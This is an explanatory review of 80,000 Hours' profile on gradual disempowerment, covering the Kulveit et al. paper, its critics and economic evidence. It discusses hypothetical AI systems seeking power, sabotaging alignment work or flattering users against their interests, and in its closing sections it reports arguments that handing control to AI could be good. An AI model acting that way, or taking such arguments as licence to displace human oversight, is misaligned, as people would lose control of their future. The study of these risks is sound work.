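# 80,000 Hours' problem profile on gradual disempowerment by AI

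## What the profile is and how 80,000 Hours ranks the problem

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in running them. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors set out the idea in a January 2025 paper. In April 2025, Cody Fenwick condensed their argument into *Gradual disempowerment*, a short problem profile for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good. In each problem profile, a writer assesses whether more people should devote their careers to a particular global problem.

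Fenwick's main claim is that people could lose control of their future to AI systems even if nobody builds a power-seeking one. Researchers call an AI system power-seeking if it tries to gain control against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and aligned if it does what its developer or user intends. Power-seeking AI had long been the main worry at 80,000 Hours. In Fenwick's scenario, companies and governments compete, those that hand work and decisions to AI do better, and the others follow until people have little say left.

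### How it could happen at a bank

Cash machines did not put all bank tellers out of work, because the tellers had other tasks to move to. Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) starts from this fact in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, another 80,000 Hours article, and then imagines a machine that also manages the bank's IT systems, contributes to its strategy and advises its customers, for less than the staff cost. Suppose one bank installs such a system and makes more money, and its competitors do the same. Some years later the bank's directors overrule the system, perhaps because its advice brings in fees but serves customers badly. Fenwick writes that the share price of a company in this position might plummet, because the AI had the better business strategy. Suppose this happens to the bank, and the directors back down. They still have every legal power they started with, and the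 system has not disobeyed anyone, but overruling it would lose the bank too much money.

The bank is part of an economy. Economies, states and cultures are *societal systems*, meaning large structures that people take part in and that shape their lives. *Societal alignment* is the degree to which such a system produces what people want. It is different from AI alignment. In the example, the bank's software does what its owners asked for, while the economy around it serves people less and less well.

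People influence a societal system partly through *explicit control*, or deliberate steering. A bank's shareholders vote, its customers can take their money elsewhere, and citizens elect a government that regulates it. People also have *implicit control*, the influence that comes from being needed. A bank that cannot open without its tellers has to keep them reasonably content, and a teller can refuse a manager's order to cheat customers. Once software does the tellers' work, they lose this influence, even if shareholders and citizens can still vote.

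How bad gradual disempowerment would be depends on how far it goes. *Relative disempowerment* means losing one's share of influence while staying well off, like a former teller who lives comfortably on a state payment but has no say in anything. *Absolute disempowerment* means losing the ability to secure even basic needs. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Fenwick thinks gradual disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe, but critics disagree.

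### What "pressing" means

80,000 Hours (2026) says its mission is to provide free research, information and support to help people find high-impact careers. It had grown to 50 staff by May 2026 (Koehler, 2026). It considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

80,000 Hours' staff use the word "pressing" in a narrow sense. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of the organisation's career guide, defines the most pressing problems as those where "an extra year of work will have the greatest impact". How pressing a problem is therefore depends on what one more person would achieve, which can differ from how much harm the problem does. Climate change is at the bottom of the main list, partly because so many people and so much money already go to it. The staff concede in the notes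 to the problem list that it would have to be totally different if everyone followed their advice.

They judge pressingness by asking how big a problem is (scale), how few people and resources already go to it (neglectedness), and how much progress extra effort would bring (solvability). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these questions into a product:

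good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The brackets stand for scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order, and the intermediate terms cancel. The framework uses logarithmic scores because real problems differ by factors of thousands. Two points mean a factor of ten, and one can add the scores instead of multiplying. A problem gets 16 points for scale if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10%, and 14 if solving it would cut the risk by 1%. A field with ten full-time workers gets 10 points for neglectedness, and one with a thousand gets 6. Solvability ranges from 0 points, if doubling the effort would solve a ten-thousandth of the problem, to 8, if it would solve the whole problem.

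The profile gives no such scores, but the scale shows which ones would matter most. If two readers' estimates of how likely gradual disempowerment is differ tenfold, their scores would differ by two points. If ten people work on it and a thousand work on keeping AI systems aligned, it scores four points higher on neglectedness. Solvability alone can change the total by eight points, a factor of ten thousand, and it is what Fenwick can say least about. Neglectedness is also harder to estimate than it looks. Political scientists who study how states treat citizens they do not need, or economists who study automation, may be working on the problem without calling it by this name. The framework leaves such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and corrects for it under solvability, where it makes a problem look harder to advance.

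### A short profile with an "exploratory" label

The narration of Fenwick's *Gradual disempowerment* (2025) came out on 4 April 2025 and lasts about 13 minutes. 80,000 Hours lists the depth of its research as "Exploratory" at the top of the written version, and as "In-depth" for *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. The power-seeking profile also has an overall verdict, "Recommended - highest priority", while *Gradual disempowerment* has no overall verdict and no probability. 80,000 Hours' archive of Fenwick's articles also includes the power-seeking profile and others on AI-enabled power grabs and the moral status of digital minds, so inexperience with the subject does not explain these differences.

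Fenwick takes six claims from the Kulveit paper, sketches how events might unfold, and then discusses doubts. 80,000 Hours feels "very uncertain" about how likely the scenarios are, partly because they are hard to separate from the danger of power-seeking AI and from the question of whether digital minds have moral status. It is also unclear which remedies would work, if any. Fenwick lists reasons to give the problem less weight but does not answer them. They include the possibilities that advanced AI might help people solve the problem by default and that good solutions may not exist.

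80,000 Hours makes a modest recommendation that more people should study the problem and some should probably specialise in it. This fits the organisation's method better than it may seem to, because exploring an untouched problem counts as valuable under its framework. Such a problem may turn out to be more solvable than it looked, and even a first researcher who found that nothing could be done would save later ones the trouble. This argument supports a small number of exploratory careers, but not a large number without some evidence on solvability.

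80,000 Hours has changed the page since it first appeared. The copy saved in April 2026 links to later interviews, including one that 80,000 Hours' interviewer Robert Wiblin recorded on 21 August 2025 with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper. No later version of the page had been found by early December 2026.

### Where the problem stands on the list

80,000 Hours published Fenwick's profile in the same month it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with people at most economically valuable mental work. In explaining the decision, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that some people would disagree because they expected AGI later, thought it less dangerous, or preferred an organisation that covered many causes.

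80,000 Hours updated its problem list next, on 26 June 2025. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, the staff explained that they had ranked AI first since 2016 but had written mostly about power-seeking systems. As AI advanced, "more issues have come into view". They placed a profile on AI-enabled power grabs near the top, next to power-seeking AI. A power grab is a form of *power concentration*, in which a small group of people gains most of the power while everyone else loses it. Gradual disempowerment ranked lower, among the "emerging priorities", with the moral status of digital minds and s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). The staff described these problems as more speculative for now, but possibly critical as AI develops. They expected to change their minds, "possibly quite a lot".

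80,000 Hours' ranking of gradual disempowerment has hardly changed. In its March 2026 list, 80,000 Hours grouped the emerging problems after engineered pandemics and before war between great powers, and gave gradual disempowerment a single line about competition forcing humanity to cede control to AI bit by bit. By November 2026, "Loss of control" had replaced "Power-seeking AI systems" as the first heading under the core problems, but the site menu still listed gradual disempowerment among the emerging priorities. The organisation's May 2026 strategy statement lists power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks as examples of its focus, but does not mention gradual disempowerment.

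In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, another chapter of the career guide, co-founder Benjamin Todd calls loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics "nearly tied" at the top. But he adds that the right person could have an even greater impact by helping to pioneer an emerging issue, and he gives gradual disempowerment as an example, so its place in the second group is not quite a low rank. He also writes that there are no convincing proposals to prevent it yet. These claims are compatible, since a pioneer's value lies in finding the first proposals, but the advice then depends on who "the right person" is.

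80,000 Hours' descriptions of the problem are not quite consistent. Todd calls the name "a bit of a misnomer", because the process could be fast. *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, the site's introduction to AI careers, says humanity's ability to shape the future "could slowly erode" if AI systems take over key decisions and their goals are not aligned with human flourishing. A newcomer could easily take that condition to describe misaligned AI and miss what sets Fenwick's claim apart.

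How much weight the ranking deserves depends on a reader's view of AI in general. 80,000 Hours says it bases its list on the belief that AGI could come very soon and have lasting effects, concern for all future generations, and willingness to support work whose effect is very uncertain. The ranking of gradual disempowerment depends on all three more than most of the other rankings do. Since April 2025, the staff have no longer investigated problems unrelated to advanced AI, so they now compare judgements about AI problems that they keep under review with older judgements about everything else.

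### Who makes the ranking

In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank problems and careers?*, published in 2023, Vasco Grilo, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whose opinions inform the rankings and how they are weighted. Grilo thought the question mattered because of the organisation's reach. In a 2022 survey of about 3,480 people in the effective altruism movement, 58% said that 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. Arden Koehler, then the website director, replied that there was no voting and no formula. Koehler surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, started from the previous list, and made the final call, so Koehler's own views could be expected to have "an outsized influence". The organisation did not publish the surveys. It had previously published numerical scores but dropped them because they had not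 really driven its views and suggested a precision it did not have.

The reply is frank, and dropping scores that nobody relied on is defensible. But without scores, an outsider can check a placement only by reading the profile, and this profile is short and exploratory. Koehler's description also predates the June 2025 revision, in which the staff gave reasons for the new list but did not explain how they had weighed the advice they received.

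Some of that advice comes from organisations with ties to 80,000 Hours. Fenwick's profile suggests four places to do research on gradual disempowerment, including the research group Forethought and Coefficient Giving, the grant-making organisation known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours names both, in the notes to its problem list, as sources of the research and advice behind its rankings. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and created the first version of the scale, neglectedness and solvability framework. Forethought's founder, William MacAskill, co-founded 80,000 Hours. The profile discloses only the funding, in a footnote. These ties don't count against the argument about AI, but they make agreement among the three organisations weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected organisations would be.

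## The argument taken from the "Gradual Disempowerment" paper

Kulveit wrote the January 2025 paper with Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented the argument again that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Position* (2025), a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view. They report no experiments and give no probability of their own. Fenwick repeats their six claims in the same order, but several changes of wording alter what a reader has to accept.

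### Why economies and states serve people at present

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that societal systems broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Fenwick makes this claim about human "interests", and adds in a note that these systems also produce wars and pollution but have, on balance, let people become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. What people want can differ from what is in their interests. An economy that supplies someone with videos until three in the morning gives them what they want but may harm their interests. "Gradual Disempowerment" does not strictly separate the two either, and the abstract of its conference version replaces "interests" with "preferences".

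Kulveit and colleagues argue that explicit and implicit control keep societal systems in line, and that implicit control is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence". Fenwick lists voting, consumer demand and reliance on human labour together, which hides how they are connected. Most consumers have money because somebody needs their work, so if their work is no longer needed, they also lose power as consumers.

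### What changes when nobody needs the workers

Most of the argument rests on Kulveit and colleagues' claim that if societal systems came to rely less on human labour and thinking, people would be less able to steer them, and the systems "might drift further from providing what humans want". Fenwick makes a stronger prediction on the same evidence, writing that such systems "will be less aligned with human interests".

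In the economy, people's influence depends on wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that pay for labour has stayed at about 60% for over a century. In their example, farmers, transport workers and baristas supply coffee mainly to earn money, and customers can buy it because they earn money too. If AI did most of this work, wages would disappear, firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and strikes would no longer be a threat. An industry could also use AI to replace people who refused to work for it on moral grounds.

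In its discussion of culture, "Gradual Disempowerment" treats ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person, like organisms that need a host. A belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a successful belief can be. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on material could spread ideas without human carriers, which would remove this limit. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that users made famous in early 2023. Their posts about it ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later draw similar behaviour out of an unrelated model, Llama 3.1. The paper concedes that Sydney did little harm. Sydney is also weak evidence that ideas could spread without human carriers, since it spread largely because people found it fascinating. Fenwick's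 cultural example, media companies using AI to make more addictive content, has the same weakness, because these companies still need a human audience.

Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow a government, and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could take over these jobs, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grow.

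"Gradual Disempowerment" uses as a precedent the *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can spend its money on keeping elites and the army loyal. The paper cites a 1987 book on Arab states for this and discusses no exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives can survive it. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, unlike a fully automated state. The precedent could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

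An invented example shows how workers could become richer while losing power. Suppose that workers earn 60 of a country's output of 100, and that the state taxes all earnings and profits at 30%. AI then takes over most jobs. Output triples, wages fall to 15, and the state pays workers an untaxed 60 to compensate.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
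| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Part of revenue that comes from wages | 18 (60%) | 4.5 (5%) |
| State payment to workers | 0 | 60 |
| Workers' income before tax | 60 | 75 |
| Part of workers' income that comes from the state | 0% | 80% |

The state can afford this because, after paying the workers, it has 30 left for everything else, as much as before. But a general strike would once have cost it at least 18 of its 30 in revenue, and now it would cost 4.5 of 90. If a later government stopped the payment, workers would be left with a quarter of their original wages. Redistribution has given the state power over them, as Kulveit and colleagues warn it might.

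The example leaves out workers' votes and any capital they own. The arithmetic doesn't show that a government would cut off people who can vote it out of office. That conclusion depends on a further claim in "Gradual Disempowerment" that elections lose much of their power over a government once the state can do without its citizens' work, taxes and military service. The paper's main evidence for this claim is the rentier states.

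### Whether AI is replacing workers

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that where a system already rewards outcomes that hurt people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. For example, a bank teller might hesitate to sell a customer a bad product, but software built to bring in fees would not. Fenwick adds that AI may outcompete human workers for key roles, partly because it can follow directions "more ruthlessly".

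This addition fills a gap, because none of the paper's six claims is that AI will replace people, and the claim about reliance on human labour begins with "if". "Gradual Disempowerment" does argue for replacement elsewhere, but mostly on grounds other than ruthlessness. Firms can copy software cheaply and run it day and night, and they owe it no minimum wage or social security contributions. People also have less reason to train for a job once they expect AI to take it over. Fenwick is right to make replacement part of the argument, but ruthlessness is a small part of the reason to expect it.

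At first sight, US income figures fit the argument. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers' share of business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figure is preliminary, and the Bureau will publish a revision on 8 December. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the share stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. On a broader measure, reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of national income. *Gradual Disempowerment* bases its claim of a stable 60% share on a different series, but that claim now looks dated.

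The fall is poor evidence about AI, however. Labour's share has been declining for decades, GDN Online reported, partly because of weaker unions and globalisation. People also worked about as much as before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year to the third quarter, while real hourly pay rose by 1.0% and output per hour by 2.1%. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but saw signs that AI was substituting for younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, Reuters reported.

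These figures measure what firms have done, and firms take time to reorganise work around what AI agents can do. Even rising wages would not refute the argument, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. The early stages would look like ordinary economic growth. Mass replacement is still a forecast, which the income figures cannot yet confirm or rule out.

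### Whether trouble in one system would spread

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that societal systems depend on each other, so misalignment in one can worsen the others. Fenwick says much the same. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes. An obvious reply is that the systems also restrain each other, since states regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these connections have no built-in tendency to favour people. That is true, but it shows only that problems can spread. Something would still have to make them spread faster than people can correct them.

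In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises this part of the paper and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He objects that all the feedback in both scenarios is reinforcing, so that each loss of influence leads to the next and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people who feel threatened by a technology interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to develop differently, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment*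 describes disempowerment as "global and permanent".

The charge is slightly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances, call revolution the population's last resort, and propose remedies, but they expect the forces of resistance to weaken. Jedlička acknowledges that they mention revolt, and concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Even if people revolted, the outcome could still be the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

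"Gradual Disempowerment" gives competitive pressure as the main reason resistance might fail. This pressure acts on countries as well as on firms like the bank. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least say. Companies also have a strong reason to get round rules that cost them a lot of money.

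This is a good answer to resistance by one firm or one small country. It is weaker against a law that binds every competitor in a large market, because a bank that must keep human staff loses nothing to a rival under the same law. Between countries, the answer depends on governments failing to agree on limits, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that international coordination could make a difference. They expect automated police and armies to make protest ineffective, but governments still depend on human soldiers and taxpayers, so people who resist now have leverage they might lose later. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate whether resistance or automation would move faster. Neither does Jedlička, who considers the timing of such conflicts hard to predict.

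The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, and that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, struggled to turn their money into wins. PBS News, in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), reported that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had campaigned on a hard line against data centres. Newsweek, in *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), counted 13 with pro-AI records among the 15 House Republicans who lost. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

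In this election the AI industry's money did not easily buy political power, and the voters' reaction is the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the paper. But much of their anger was about nearby building sites and the cost of living. A government could restrict data centres to satisfy these voters and still hand more of its own decisions to AI.

### How far it could go

The paper's last claim is that if societal systems become increasingly misaligned, especially together, this "would likely culminate" in people being unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Fenwick writes that humans "could" become disempowered, "perhaps permanently". These claims are closer than they look, because Kulveit and colleagues describe what would follow once the systems had already become misaligned, while Fenwick's "could" covers the whole chain of events. Fenwick's wording is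 still easier to defend against Jedlička, because it leaves room for people to push back.

Fenwick leaves out the paper's distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe both for each of the three systems. In the relative version, the economy booms and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law is. The paper compares human culture in this version to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In the absolute version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable, or the law becomes so complex that nobody can follow it without AI.

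The workers in the invented example suffer only relative disempowerment, since their income rises from 60 to 75 while their share of output falls from 60% to 25%. They would become destitute only if whoever controls the other 225 also stopped supporting them and nobody could prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues describe ways this could happen but give much less reason to think it likely. Fenwick moves from lost influence to unmet needs to possible extinction within three sentences, so someone who has read only the profile may not notice that each step needs its own argument.

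The profile also omits the blunt statement in "Gradual Disempowerment" that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Fenwick says it is unclear what the best interventions are, which sounds more hopeful. Someone deciding whether to spend a career on the problem would want to know the paper's view.

Fenwick adds a story in stages. First, early adopters succeed, as at the bank. Later, officials find that they do not understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. Later still, there might be signs that the systems are pursuing measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people. The paper contains most of these elements, but not in this order. The order helps answer Jedlička, because early adopters who are winning have no reason to resist. It fits the midterms less well, since many voters objected early.

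Fenwick also allows that a handover could be good. People might flourish under benevolent AI systems, or decide one day to leave the future to AI systems they consider "worthy descendants". Fenwick worries about a handover that happens by accident and that few people would endorse. Kulveit and colleagues set a stricter standard, writing that even if living standards never fell, losing the ability to direct resources towards humanity's chosen ends would be "an enormous loss of human potential".

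## Whether this is a separate risk, and whether it would be a catastrophe

Three of the doubts Fenwick lists concern the danger itself. Once people have avoided the other risks from AI, advanced systems may help them avoid this one. AI that is not scheming may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, even if it leaves people with less influence. And the outcome might be good, or nearly as good as other futures. The profile gives each doubt a sentence or two. Critics of the Kulveit paper argue them more fully, but that paper makes stronger claims than the profile, so some of their objections don't apply to the profile.

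### Whether people would keep power as owners

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a set of rough notes on the paper, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Davidson, whom 80,000 Hours has interviewed about AI-enabled coups, accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own capital and that AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, Davidson expects these to fall to roughly the cost of running the systems, since companies can add computing power quickly. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. He therefore expects economic power to become highly concentrated but remain with humans.

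The bank fits this description. The tellers have lost their influence and the directors have lost much of theirs, but the shareholders are still getting what they want.

Owners could fall behind if they spend their returns or invest less well. Ian Turner, commenting on the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2025, asked whether AI systems with better returns would eventually own all the capital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems own 1% of capital and that everyone earns 10% a year. If the AI systems reinvest everything and people spend half of what they earn, the AI share passes 50% after about 99 years. If people also reinvest everything, it stays at 1%. AI systems can gain a share only if they are allowed to own capital, and Davidson sees no competitive reason to allow it. A person can let an AI make money without oversight and still keep the profits.

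In the discussion below Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that property and taxation both depend on the state, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state completely. A commenter standing in for Kulveit answered that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This explains why people would be more exposed if the state turned against them, but not why the state would turn against the owners. Once most tax revenue comes from profits, as in the earlier example, the state needs the owners more than before.

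In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud suggests how even owners might lose out later. He imagines people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling, until land or energy runs short. A family with an acre to itself might then look "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings. This would turn relative disempowerment into absolute. Duvenaud calls it one of the fuzzier parts of the story and admits that people might go on collecting a small rent forever.

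Davidson argues that people with money will also influence culture, because they will decide what sells even if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want in the first place. He points to anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power, that influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter. Another commenter doubted that volume would be decisive, because if AI content can hold people's attention about as well as anything can, groups that fund 1% of it might compete on equal terms with those that fund the other 99%.

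### What happened to kings and aristocrats

Kulveit also argues that formal power need not be real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the 13th century. The king then had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money, but now he has neither power. Duvenaud adds the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

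A commenter on Davidson's post replied that kings did not lose their power subtly or seamlessly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI of France was executed too. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, knowing what had happened to the others. On this reading, the closest parallel is AI systems taking some countries by force while the rest surrender, which is much nearer to the usual fear about power-seeking AI.

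The aristocrats are a better precedent, since as far as Duvenaud knows they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms. But they owned land while other people owned the factories. In Davidson's scenario the existing owners also own the AI systems, so the aristocrats' decline is weak evidence that owners would lose out to those systems.

Kulveit's point about institutions is harder to dismiss. He thinks that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves it more than they control it. If government AI systems serve the state, officials will come to approve whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why leaders who saw this coming would not change the systems' goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the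 state's official aims, such as protecting its people. The bank's directors could change their software's goals too, but the share price would fall. Whether a president is in the same position depends on how hard the few leading countries and companies are competing.

### How well aligned the AI would have to be

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either end in power concentration or depend on misaligned AI. Kulveit disagrees if "aligned" means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He agrees if it means something far more demanding, such as carrying out what humanity would want on reflection. Their disagreement is only partly about the definition of "aligned". Davidson replied that even on the weaker definition, he is much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about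 power-seeking AI.

Davidson finds the idea most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but not seeking power. Such a system might flatter its users and neglect their long-term interests. He doubts that this state would last, because millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, could work on alignment for years while disempowerment unfolded. Each improvement would help with the next if the systems were aligned enough to make progress. If they sabotaged the work, the problem would again be power-seeking AI. He allows that they might neither make progress nor sabotage the work.

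Another of the paper's co-authors described how mild misalignment could persist even if researchers know how to align AI. If the aligned version performs worse, a company that uses it may lose to one that does not, leaving society with misaligned AI. The co-author also objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as plausible as power-seeking AI or a coup. Davidson agreed and qualified the post.

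Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But he is responding to the paper's claim that aligning individual systems is not enough. Fenwick's profile assumes only that people prevent AI from scheming and seeking power, and it describes systems that advance "proxies of success" to people's detriment. Davidson would probably call many of those systems misaligned. He gives no number for that scenario, which he considers "distinct and interesting" but much less worrying than power-seeking AI.

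### Where it overlaps with power concentration

80,000 Hours' own work on power concentration supports part of Davidson's case. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes an America where the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins, and voters are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people know and believe. Everyone else experiences relative disempowerment, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, except that a handful of people make the decisions.

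| | Who tries to seize power? | Who ends up with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI | AI systems | AI systems |
| AI-enabled coup | A few people | Those people |
| Gradual power concentration | Possibly nobody | Owners, executives and officials |
| Gradual disempowerment of everyone | Possibly nobody | No human being |

A worker living on state payments might not notice the difference between the last two rows, because they would have no say over the rest of the economy in either case. The difference matters more over the long run, because oligarchs can quarrel or change their minds, and under them at least some people's wishes still shape the future.

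Davidson accepts that the third row describes a new way for power to concentrate, because no elite has to plan it. Hadshar does not claim to know how important it is. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post about her profile of the problem, she says she wishes people better understood the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse". The intelligence curse is the idea, also central to the Kulveit paper, that governments will stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need.

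80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* has the same "exploratory" label as Fenwick's profile but calls its subject one of the world's most pressing issues. If Davidson is right, much of the research Fenwick wants would also be research on that higher-ranked problem.

### Whether aligned advisers would warn people in time

Davidson argues that if everyone in power had a truthful and very capable AI adviser, a leader heading for disaster would hear about it and change course. He uses this argument when he asks how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies could all lose power. It is also a fuller version of Fenwick's first doubt. In comments on LessWrong, Duvenaud credits Ryan Greenblatt, another critic of the paper, with a similar objection and concedes that the paper did not directly address it.

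Duvenaud answers that good advice may not solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race. They might also race to be the first to commit to threats, and the less sophisticated ones might refuse any deal that could make them lose their power later. Duvenaud is not certain of his view, and he thinks the main question is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

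Davidson expects them to be manageable, because only a few leaders have to agree and they will deal with each other repeatedly. To see why repetition helps, suppose two leaders each gain 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a leader who races alone gains 5. Racing alone brings an extra 2 in the first year, but if the other leader then races too, both gain 2 less in every later year than if they had held back. Holding back is better for both, provided each can see what the other is doing and can still respond a year later.

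Either condition could fail. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the paper, describes a problem with the first. One country's AI cannot confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, and the other country may refuse the inspection for fear of giving away an advantage. The second condition fails if a year's lead is enough to win for good.

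Honest representatives may also have too little to bargain with. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city and have humans sincerely speaking up for them. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then go broke paying rent. Davidson, answering a similar comparison, pointed out that the human economy makes nothing for monkeys, while an AI economy would still produce goods and services for people.

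Some people may not want the warning. A commenter on Davidson's post asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. In the strongest case Davidson makes for the paper, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering truthful AI on subjects that make them look bad, and the few people who still want the truth control less than 1% of the world's wealth. A leader might also hear the warning and not care. The co-author who wrote about the cost of alignment imagines someone choosing to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting an AI take over.

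Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. He argues that AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that this honesty may carry over to other subjects. He also thinks advisers are more likely to warn people too little about a much worse future than about everyone's death. If so, they would protect people better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment.

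### Whether losing control would be bad

Fenwick's third doubt covers very different futures. In one, benevolent AI systems run a society where people are happy and flourishing, which Fenwick says could look like a utopia. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. By the paper's stricter standard, people in this society would still have suffered an enormous loss. Whether this outcome was a catastrophe would depend largely on whether they could take back control, because if they couldn't, their happiness would last only as long as the systems stayed benevolent.

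In another future, AI systems without conscious experiences gradually replace people. If value depends on someone's experience, nothing good would remain, however much the systems achieved. Fenwick describes this as a possible "catastrophic loss". Nobody can yet be sure which digital minds would have moral status, so people might let this happen believing that their successors were living wonderful lives.

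In a January 2025 comment on the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett defends a peaceful decline in human power. He uses the example of aristocrats to reach the opposite conclusion from Duvenaud's. Aristocrats lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that most people don't regret this, because individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off and almost everyone else gained. He adds that AI systems may matter morally too, and compares them to children who grow up and pursue their own goals. He thinks the distinction between sentient and non-sentient minds matters more than the one between humans and machines, so his argument doesn't defend replacing humans with AI that has no experiences.

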